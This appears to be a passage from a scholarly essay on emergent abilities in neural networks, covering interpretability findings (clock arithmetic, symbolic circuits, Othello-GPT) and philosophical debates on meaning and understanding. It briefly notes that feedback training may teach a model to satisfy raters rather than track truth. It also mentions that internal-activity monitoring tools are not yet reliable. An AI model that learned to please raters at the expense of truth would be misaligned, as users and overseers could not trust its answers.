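Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator does arithmetic very well, but engineers built in each of its methods, and it can't adapt them to new kinds of problems. They define intelligence as solving a broad range of problems with a few coarse-grained ideas, adapting them by analogy and using little effort. Physicists, for instance, apply the same inverse-square law to gravity, electric forces and sound. In 2025 Krakauer and colleagues thought that language models showed emergent capability at best. They remarked that a gifted mathematician is not just a vast collection of calculators, and saw little reason to expect intelligence from the models.

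The mathematical results of autumn 2026 have made this view of what models can do outdated. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the solutions to hard problems. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

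The distinction still holds because it concerns how a system reaches its answers. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do as much work as one agent working for a century, so they are not obviously doing more with less. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems but called this only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. We also can't tell from a correct proof which ideas inside the model produced it. Still, Krakauer and colleagues make intelligence harder to attribute than necessary by building low effort into its definition, since a deep idea is no less deep if a system found it through a search that took a lot of computation.

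### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

All three of Berti and colleagues' questions have good answers for one very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add numbers on an imaginary clock with 113 hours. On this clock 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums for training and kept the rest for testing. The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, but it had only one layer and about 227,000 parameters.

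A network trained on a set of sums quickly learned to answer all of them correctly, but it did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced around a circle, so that adding 80 means turning the circle by 80 steps. The network represents a number *a* by its position on such a circle, cos(2π*ka*/113) and sin(2π*ka*/113), where *k* determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are. It uses five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its middle part then combines the positions of *a* and *b* using an identity from school trigonometry,

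cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*,

and the matching identity for sines. In the last step, the network computes

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

for each possible answer *c* and adds up the results for the five values of *k*. It gives the answer with the highest total.

If *c* is correct, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113. Every cosine is then 1, and the total is 5. For a wrong answer, the five waves are out of step and partly cancel. Here are the correct answer to 50 + 80 and three wrong ones, with all five waves weighted equally:

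| Answer *c* | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

A single wave would hardly be enough. With *k* = 14 alone, the answer 9 scores 0.998, because it is 8 steps from 17 and 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost a full turn. The other waves rule it out, and none of the 112 wrong answers totals more than 2.6. The real network weights the waves somewhat differently, but it works the same way.

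To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's output, and its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, the network did slightly better, and its loss fell by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in its middle part with formulas built from the waves. The loss rose by only 3%, and the accuracy didn't change.

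The third question is whether we can now predict the network's behavior without using its weights. The network gives each possible answer to each sum a score, about 1.4 million scores in all. A weighted sum of the five waves accounts for 95% of the variation in them, so five frequencies and five coefficients predict most of what the network computes with 227,000 parameters. The formula also predicts how highly the network scores each wrong answer and what will happen if somebody removes a wave, which we couldn't predict just from knowing that the network adds correctly.

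The network clearly meets two of Krakauer and colleagues' conditions, compression and novel bases, and its sudden improvement during training resembles criticality. Scaling did not cause the improvement, because the network stayed the same size. The network generalises to new sums but not to new kinds of task.

### What changed before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished method, they could look for it in copies of the network from earlier in training. They measured the loss when they kept only the five frequencies, and this loss falls as the wave method takes shape. They also measured the loss on the training sums when they removed those frequencies, which rises as the network comes to rely on them.

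During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training sums and did not use the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, both measurements showed the wave method gradually forming, while ordinary loss on training and test sums stayed flat. Test performance improved suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network shed what it had memorised.

Weight decay, which keeps shrinking every weight towards zero during training, caused the change. Both methods get the training sums right, but the wave method works with smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never grokked.

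*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes how Varma and colleagues developed this into a theory in 2023. In the theory, a network can form one circuit that memorises and another that generalises, and training favours the more efficient one. Memorising becomes less efficient with every extra example, whereas a general method stays equally efficient however many examples there are. The theory predicted two effects that Varma and colleagues then observed. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising after further training on a smaller set of examples. In "semi-grokking", a network generalises late and only partly.

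Nanda and colleagues provide the kind of mechanism critics ask for. They name the parts, say what each does and how they fit together, and correctly predict the result of interfering with them. They also show why the network became able to add. It had the same units and connections after 1,000 passes as after 14,000, and only the values of its weights had changed. Saying that addition emerges in complex enough networks doesn't explain the network's success, because it leaves out those changes.

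However, Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when the jump would come. They defined their measurements using the finished network, so nobody could have taken them while training the first network of this kind. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, even though it covered only one small network and one simple task.

### A circuit for abstract patterns

Language models have many components called attention heads. For each token, a head determines how much information to take from each earlier token. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how these heads work together in Meta's Llama-3.1 70B. They gave the model patterns of random tokens, such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", and then the start of a third, "ks ixe". The pattern is ABA, so the next token should be "ks". Other prompts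 used the pattern ABB. After two examples, the model was right 95% of the time. It can't have learned the answers from ordinary text, because the tokens were arbitrary.

Yang and colleagues found that three kinds of head do this in sequence:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the tokens within each example and mark them with their roles, A or B.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the sequence of roles to predict the next role.
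3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* look up which token has that role in the unfinished example.

To test the first stage, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts in which the same token has role A in one and role B in the other, then copied the output of the early heads from one prompt into the other. As they expected, the model's scores shifted towards the answer that the other rule would give. They also switched off heads of each kind, starting with the most influential, and the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they started with the least influential heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same effect.

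The roles are largely independent of the tokens that fill them. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell ABA from ABB using the heads' outputs for one set of tokens, and it was more than 98% accurate on completely different tokens. But the outputs also carried some information about the tokens themselves, so the model may only approximate the exact way a traditional program handles symbols.

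This answers Berti and colleagues' first two questions well and the third partly. Knowing the circuit makes it possible to predict how interfering with it will change the model's answers to these puzzles, but is much less useful for predicting anything else the model does. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in letter puzzles and verbal analogies, although for verbal analogies the heads that mattered most varied from one relation to another.

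The circuit can also be present before the model does well. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families while varying the number of examples in the prompt. With one example, accuracy was 17%. Copying in activations from prompts with a different number of examples raised it to 88%. Further examples seem to strengthen a circuit that already works. Lu and colleagues traced many abilities to learning from examples in the prompt, and Wessel's results partly explain how that learning happens for these puzzles.

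### More varied data in a network of the same size

Yang and colleagues also tested four versions of GPT-2, an older model with up to 1.5 billion parameters. These did poorly on the puzzles, and the researchers found no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads in them. They suggested that symbolic mechanisms may appear only beyond a certain scale of model or training data.

A later experiment suggests that size wasn't the reason the smallest GPT-2 failed. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks with the same dimensions on nothing but puzzles like these. To test whether the networks used abstract roles, they subtracted the average activation for one role at the third token of an example and added the average for the other. They then measured the flip rate, the percentage of cases in which the network switched to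 the other rule's answer.

| What the networks trained on | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 different examples | 100% |
| 100 different tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 different tokens, 2 rules | Close to 100% |

Li and Webb kept the networks the same size while changing the variety of their training data. With varied data, learning the rule was easier than memorising what particular tokens do. Some networks trained on few tokens also switched to abstract roles when training continued long after they had mastered the puzzles. Attention heads weren't necessary, since plain networks without attention developed the same signs of symbolic processing.

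An ordinary test could have failed to show the difference between these networks. In one experiment, Li and Webb gave every token a fixed role during training, so that some always appeared as A and others always as B. The networks scored almost perfectly on new puzzles of the same kind, but their flip rate was near zero. When Li and Webb then reversed the roles, networks trained with many tokens still succeeded, but those trained with few failed because they had learned which tokens go where instead of the rule.

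Li and Webb showed that a network with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 can be large enough to develop abstract roles. Their networks only had to solve these puzzles, though. A network that also has to learn grammar, facts and everything else in ordinary text may well need to be larger before it has capacity for such roles.

Their small networks solved the puzzles somewhat differently from Llama. They had symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds. Instead, they rotated their internal representation, depending on the rule, so that either the A token or the B token ended up where the output layer reads it. The same ability can therefore have different mechanisms, so researchers who find one in a small network still have to check whether larger networks use it.

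### How attention can narrow suddenly

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) examines why such mechanisms often appear suddenly during training. Attention is "sparse" when a head attends mostly to a few tokens. In the paper's simplest task, the network receives a sequence of *T* tokens, each consisting of *d* random numbers, and the correct output depends only on the last token. The network has to learn which token matters and how to compute the output from it.

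At first the network gives every token equal attention. If there are 512 tokens, the important one gets only 1/512 of the attention, so the network learns to use it very slowly. Until it has learned something about how to use that token, it has no reason to attend to it more than to any other. Learning to use the token and learning to attend to it speed each other up.

Let *w* measure how much the network has learned about what to do with the token, and let *s* measure how much higher it scores the important token than the others. Both start at zero. Early in training, they change approximately as follows:

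d*w*/d*t* = (1 + *s*)/τ and d*s*/d*t* = *w*/τ, where τ = *T*√*d*.

The solution is *w* = sinh(*t*/τ) and *s* = cosh(*t*/τ) − 1. At *t* = τ/10, *w* has reached 0.1 but *s* is only 0.005. By *t* = τ, *s* has grown more than a hundredfold, to 0.54. The loss therefore appears to plateau for a long time and then drop suddenly, although the equations contain no sudden change.

The length of the plateau should be roughly proportional to *T*√*d*, so doubling the sequence length should roughly double the plateau. Simulations matched this almost exactly. Zucchet and colleagues also predicted that repeating the important token *B* times would make the plateau about *B* times shorter, because the token would start with *B* times as much attention, and simulations confirmed this. Small but otherwise fairly standard transformers behaved similarly, though the exact relationship was different.

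They then tried a more realistic task, in which the network is given pairs of tokens and has to recall which token followed a given one. Repetition made this ability appear up to four times sooner, but too much repetition led the networks to learn bad shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent answer.

Zucchet and colleagues intervened on the data rather than the finished circuit, so their evidence is mainly about why and when the mechanism forms. It also covers only jumps that occur during training in networks of a fixed size. They say it is unclear whether the jumps in large language models come from longer training, greater capacity or both.

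Berti and colleagues also mention a 2025 study of multi-hop reasoning by Abramov and colleagues. A multi-hop question requires combining facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Abramov and colleagues enlarged the set of facts that their models learned from, and the models then grokked real-world questions of this kind, generalising long after their training loss had stopped improving. So grokking isn't confined to artificial problems like clock arithmetic, and researchers can bring it about by changing the data. But Berti and colleagues don't describe a circuit in this case, so by their own three questions it is much weaker evidence than the wave method or the three-stage circuit.

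### Mechanisms too large to summarise

Researchers haven't asked the three questions about most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list, and the answers may be hard to find in large models. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the circuits in one of the company's models and wrote in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that its mechanisms "can apparently only be faithfully described using an overwhelmingly large causal graph". A causal graph is a diagram of which internal features influence which others. Krakauer and colleagues quote this passage and compare such mechanisms to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job in an absurdly complicated way.

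If an enormous graph is the shortest accurate description of how a model does something, the ability has a mechanism but not a compressed one. Machamer and colleagues' definition doesn't require a mechanism to be simple, so the graph could satisfy it. The graph wouldn't satisfy Krakauer and colleagues, and it would be of limited use to someone trying to understand the model. But researchers may have missed a shorter description. For example, the clock network's weights looked like 227,000 arbitrary numbers until somebody thought of describing them as waves.

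In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the team would now concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses tools that do this for monitoring, though they aren't reliable enough to be its main defence. These translations may show what a model is doing without identifying the parts that do it.

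In a 2025 study summarised by Berti and colleagues, Chen and colleagues looked for language-related neurons in 20 models and found that these made up less than 1% of all neurons. Some responded to only one language and others to all six tested. Switching off the shared neurons did disproportionate damage. This is evidence of a common internal resource for different languages, although Chen and colleagues haven't traced everything the models do with it.

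### Havlík's case for irreducible abilities

Havlík thinks the search for mechanisms rests on a mistaken hope. He considers the abilities of neural networks genuinely emergent and calls the small and large scales "symmetrically irreducible", meaning that nobody can analytically derive a model's abilities from the behaviour of its individual neurons, or that behaviour from the abilities. He accepts that emergence is a natural process, but doubts that even a detailed description of every neuron's activity would allow us, in principle, to deduce how the model generalises.

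Havlík's strongest evidence about training is a 2021 study by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the result as much as picking new random values for all of them. He compares this sensitivity to that of the weather. He also compares networks to the cellular automata that Bedau discussed, and argues that the only way to find out what abilities training will produce is to carry it out.

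This is an argument for weak emergence in Bedau's sense. Havlík says that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic. Strong emergence would require that even someone who knew the starting weights, the data and every random choice made in training could not deduce the result by simulation, and nothing in his evidence suggests this. He sometimes writes as if he were making a stronger claim, for instance when he says that emergent phenomena in general are "brute empirical facts" and form a new order of existence with its own laws.

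The clock network is a counterexample to Havlík's claim about trained models. Nanda and colleagues started from the weights and derived a short formula, which explains why the network can add pairs of numbers it never saw in training. Havlík is right that no single neuron can do this, but the explanation also uses the connections between neurons, as any reasonable reduction would. Sensitivity to the starting weights doesn't prevent a general explanation either, since Nanda and colleagues got broadly consistent results for networks with different random starts, designs and prime numbers in place of 113.

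Because their formula lets us derive the finished network's ability to add without a simulation, that ability is also a poor example of weak emergence as Bedau defines it. But Krakauer and colleagues would count the formula as evidence for emergence. So two people could agree on everything that happens inside the network and still disagree about whether its ability to add is emergent.

Havlík's description fits current practice with large language models fairly well, since developers mostly find out what a new model can do by training and testing it. But this reflects the limits of what researchers can currently derive, and those limits can change, as they did for the clock network.

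Havlík also questions whether reduction succeeds even in physics. He points out that philosophers still debate whether thermodynamics follows entirely from the behaviour of molecules, since some derivations rely on large-scale facts. If the reduction fails, a network's abilities might be irreducible in the same way as the temperature of a gas. That would be an interesting result about how scientific theories fit together, but it wouldn't help us tell a network that had learned a rule from one that had memorised its training examples.

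## Whether these mechanisms amount to understanding meaning

Llama's three-stage circuit completes patterns such as "ks ixe ks", whose tokens mean nothing. Knowing how it does this doesn't explain how a network could learn what a word means. A mechanism can explain an ability without explaining meaning, so someone can accept everything researchers have found inside networks and still doubt that the networks understand any words.

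We can't say what is missing without a theory of what gives a word such as "coconut" its meaning. Causal theories require suitable causal links between the word and actual coconuts. Historical theories add that something in the speaker must have acquired, through evolution or learning, the function of standing for coconuts, so that applying it to a mango counts as a mistake. Inferential-role theories hold that the word gets its meaning from the inferences people draw with it, such as from "this is a coconut" to "this has a hard shell". Some philosophers also think that understanding requires conscious experience. More scale could help meet some of these requirements much more than others.

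### An octopus on the telegraph line

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

a set of pairs that match expressions (*E*) with the communicative intents (*I*) people use them to evoke. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it, and intents concern things outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" has an actual window in mind. A model trained only to predict text encounters expressions but never intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn how to match them.

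They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and it gradually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say this in reply to similar messages. Finally a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are and can't help.

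The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never reaches the things the symbols refer to.

If this argument is right, more text makes no difference, because Bender and Koller already let the octopus listen for as long as it likes. They add that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That doesn't follow, because a network can learn a method instead of a list, as the clock network did.

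Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus would eventually give itself away has also held up poorly. When they described the bear attack to GPT-2, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" But three years later, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observed that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They changed the story so that the castaways might never notice the octopus, which leaves only the question of whether its messages mean anything apart from what the castaways read into them.

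Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained to predict strings. For example, they argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub couldn't work out a program's output if it had never been shown what any program does. They concede that this code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for given inputs, and that these would give partial grounding to a learner equipped to interpret them. Many developers now also train models on images and reward them for solving tasks, so the argument doesn't directly apply to those models.

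### Robots, recordings and testimony

An older proposal, the robot reply, is to give the computer a body. In the version Searle discussed in 1980, the program runs inside a robot that has a camera and can walk about, hammer nails and eat. Searle answered that people who make this reply concede that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding, since they add causal links to the world. He also imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands back move the robot's arms and legs. He would know none of this and still not understand Chinese.

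Searle's first answer is correct, but it isn't a problem for anyone who only wants to know whether a machine could understand. His second answer has the same weakness as his response to the systems reply, because it concerns only what the man inside the room knows.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that sensors aren't enough, for a different reason. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network trained to predict how such recordings continue. The network would connect the word "dog" with the sound of barking and the sight of dogs. But it would have only recordings, just as a language model has only text, and we would still have to explain what makes its internal states refer to dogs.

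Their own explanation is both causal and historical. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others, in a chain that leads back to people who have worked with it. A language model can be a further link in that chain, because people wrote its training text and the world influenced what they wrote.

Explaining how an internal state can be wrong requires knowing its history. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be wrong about it, while neurons that detect edges can be wrong because evolution selected them to detect edges. When a network is trained to predict text, success depends on matching the text. If a joke puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, "Rome" is the correct next word. But if developers reward truthful answers, "Rome" becomes a mistake because the tower is in Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training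 with human feedback can in this way give a model's internal states the function of representing the world.

One weakness of this argument is that human raters reward answers they believe, which may be false, so a model may acquire the function of satisfying raters instead. Rewards for code that runs correctly are less open to this objection. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also raises the question of whether the models could be just as successful without referring to anything. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) allows that they refer at most derivatively, in a way that still depends on what people do in the world. Most people also refer to uranium derivatively, although they can connect many of their other words with things they have seen and touched.

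Scale has a limited role in this account. Even a tiny model trained on human writing has indirect causal links to the world. More data adds links to more things, and more parameters let the network retain more of them, but the kind of link stays the same. The function depends on what developers reward, which they can change without making the model larger. Coelho Mollo and Millière do see an indirect route from scale to function. Examples in a prompt can set a temporary task whose standard lies outside language, such as giving the right colour code for "cyan", and at the time only the largest models were good at learning new tasks this way.

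Coelho Mollo and Millière may be right about reference, but they don't claim that language models understand anything. They think grounded internal states are probably not enough for understanding.

### Meaning from a web of inferences

If inferential-role theories are right, scale can contribute to meaning more directly, because text contains a great many connections between words and a larger network can learn more of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 study in which Patel and Pavlick drew small worlds with text characters and gave models a few examples of directions such as "left" and "north". GPT-3 could apply the words in new worlds, even when all the directions had been rotated, but smaller models couldn't. In 2023 Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 networks trained only on images. The researchers could convert between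 the two kinds of representation with a linear mapping, and the representations matched better in larger networks.

The same structure can fit many different things. A description of a town that uses "left" and "right" consistently fits the town's mirror image equally well, unless the reader already knows which side is which. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that inferences alone can give meaning to logical words such as "and", but they think most other words also need causal connections to the world and a history. Disagreement about whether scale can produce meaning may therefore be only about what meaning is, rather than about what larger networks learn.

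If understanding meaning requires conscious experience, a larger network would have to become conscious before it could understand anything. Neither Seth nor Butlin's group treats size as evidence of consciousness.

### A network trained on Othello moves

Ordinary text covers too many subjects for researchers to check everything a network has learned from it. It is much easier to check what a network has learned from a board game such as Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square, because a disc may have changed colour several times.

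In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict each move in a game of Othello from the moves before it, using 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and the training data didn't include the rules or any picture of the board. Before training, the network's first choice was illegal 93.29% of the time, and afterwards only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained a new copy after removing every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games it had never seen was only 0.02%.

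Li and colleagues then used probes to test whether the network represented the state of the board. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network.

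Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why the linear probes did so badly. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of recording its colour. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. A disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal. A linear probe that works from *m* and *t* has to find numbers *a*, *b* and *c* such that

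*am* + *bt* + *c*

is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Adding the two cases for black (both 1 and both −1) gives 2*c*, which must be positive. Adding the two cases for white also gives 2*c*, which must now be negative, so no such numbers exist. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty", they were right up to 99.6% of the time.

The probes might seem accurate merely because the list of moves shows which squares are occupied and who first played there. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by comparing the probes with a baseline that assumes no disc ever changes colour. If the baseline is right about a share *f* of the squares and the probe is right about a share *a*, the probe achieves (*a* − *f*)/(1 − *f*) of the possible improvement over the baseline. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" had an accuracy of 0.99 and achieved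 92% of the possible improvement, so the network does keep track of the flips.

To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors any illegal moves it predicted and any legal moves it missed. Changing the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler change, adding one vector to the activations at each layer. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

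*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) retells an analogy Li used. A crow hears people calling out Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. Someone finds two kinds of seeds on the crow's perch, laid out in a grid that matches the board, and rearranges some of them. When the crow comes back, it calls out a move that is legal only on the rearranged board.

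These experiments weaken Bender and Koller's argument, because a network trained only on form recovered the game state that the moves depend on. But they don't solve Harnad's problem, because the network has the structure of a board but nothing in it connects that structure to actual discs on a table.

Size seems to affect whether a network uses its encoding of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even a one-layer network encodes the board, but only deeper networks use that encoding to predict moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and found that all seven learned very similar features of the board.

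### A board or a bag of heuristics

A person who keeps track of an Othello game applies one rule for flipping discs everywhere on the board. Othello-GPT may instead have learned a bag of heuristics, many local rules that are usually right and can correct one another. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. If somebody has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule can go wrong because it doesn't depend on who owned those discs.

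Singh and colleagues tried to describe each neuron with a small decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether C2 is empty. In layer 5, the trees accounted for over 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons linked to a pattern that makes a certain move legal. For moves on the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in 0.76% of positions. The neurons affect the moves their trees describe, but those moves usually kept much of their probability, so the network must have other ways to compute them.

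Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts. Late in the game, the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its internal board is complete. With few empty squares left, it may not need the whole board. But it still uses the board, since editing it late in the game changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of only 0.112 errors. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) treats such mixtures of shortcuts and board use as evidence of a world model that only partly explains what the network does.

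*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, describes how attention layers copy each disc's colour from earlier moves and reports mild evidence against other researchers' view that the network is a bag of heuristics. It also proposes, and then disproves, a theory of how the network determines which discs to flip.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines how trained networks extrapolate from a small amount of new data. One network predicted the orbits of planets very accurately, but when the researchers used it to predict forces, its predictions followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. The Othello models tended to extrapolate according to which moves were legal next. Different board positions can allow the same moves, so this suggests the networks don't use the full position in new tasks, even if they use it in the game.

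The evidence from Sudoku is more favourable. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a network that correctly completed 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles. Its representation of the puzzle is organised around the groups of cells that the rules constrain, and interventions confirmed that the network uses this representation.

The two readings of Othello-GPT are compatible. Most of Singh and colleagues' questions are about what is on particular squares, so a network that follows rules based on them must already have computed the state of at least part of the board. Some heuristics may compute the board state, which others then use to identify legal moves. If so, the network has a model of each position without having learned the general flipping rule.

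### Signs of understanding inside networks

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models have several kinds of understanding. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected.

At the lowest level, which they call conceptual understanding, a network connects different descriptions of the same thing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When the researchers raised this activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. The next level is understanding the state of the world, and their main example is Othello-GPT's representation of the board. At the highest level, principled understanding, a network replaces memorised facts with a compact method that unifies them, as the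 clock network did.

Beckmann and Queloz consider an objection based on climate models. A researcher could detect jet streams, the fast winds high in the atmosphere, in the output of a climate model that has no variable for them, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. A probe might likewise find a board that the network doesn't represent. They reply that simple linear probes can read the board, and that changing the network's representation of it changes the network's moves. They add that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, as the squares do on a real board. This last point is weaker, because Li and colleagues found a rougher version of the same layout in an untrained network.

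The interventions answer the comparison with jet streams well, but they show only that the network uses its internal board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts this but argues that calling the board a "world model" is not enough to connect it with understanding. Using a map already learned is different from being able to make new ones. Beckmann and Queloz similarly distinguish "crystallized" from "fluid" understanding, since a circuit stops adapting when training ends.

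A further difficulty at the highest level is that the clock network can only add numbers on a clock. A pocket calculator also applies a general method to sums it has never been given, and few people think it understands addition. If the network understands because it, unlike the calculator, learned its method, then two machines with identical circuits could differ in whether they understand, and looking inside them wouldn't tell us which one does.

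Beckmann and Queloz make a better case that these kinds of organisation are part of understanding than that they are enough for it. Their clearest example of principled understanding, the highest level, is a tiny network, so scale doesn't explain how a network reaches that level.

### What the proofs of 2026 change

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 make it very hard to believe that language models only repeat or lightly rearrange their training text, which is often what people mean when they say the models only imitate. OpenAI's model had no existing proof of the Unique Games Conjecture to copy, and its proof used a new construction. The proof may combine known techniques, but most human proofs do too.

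The results are also relevant to meaning, but only for some words. If mathematical terms get their meaning from their role in inferences, a system that can find new valid proofs has much of what it needs to understand them. This doesn't show that the system understands "coconut", because according to causal theories of meaning, that word must also be causally linked to coconuts.

Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, so impressive performance could in principle prove them wrong. It can't prove Searle wrong, because he assumed from the start that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. A defender of Searle can therefore accept every one of the new proofs without conceding that the programs understand them. Mathematics suits this position, because a computer can check a fully formalised proof by applying rules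 to strings of symbols, and nobody credits the checking program with understanding. Finding a proof is far harder than checking one, but a man with a rule book and enough time could carry out the same steps as any program that found one.

However, if understanding makes no detectable difference to a system, it explains nothing about that system. Yudkowsky tests the word "emergent" by deleting it to see whether anything changes, and the same test works here. Deleting "without understanding it" from "the model found the proof without understanding it" would not change any prediction about the model.

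Searle could answer that he knows the difference from his own case, since he understands English and not Chinese. But others can easily detect that difference by asking him in English to point to what a given Chinese symbol stands for, which he can't do. The difference becomes undetectable only when we consider the whole room, because Searle has stipulated that its answers are perfect.

This objection doesn't prove that the room understands. Something that explains no behaviour could still exist, and if understanding involves experience, it could matter a great deal to whoever has it. An internal difference can also be detectable without affecting the answers. Li and Webb changed their networks' activations and found that some networks gave correct answers without using abstract roles. If a defender of Searle could name such a difference between brains and computers, and say why meaning depends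 on it, researchers could look for it.
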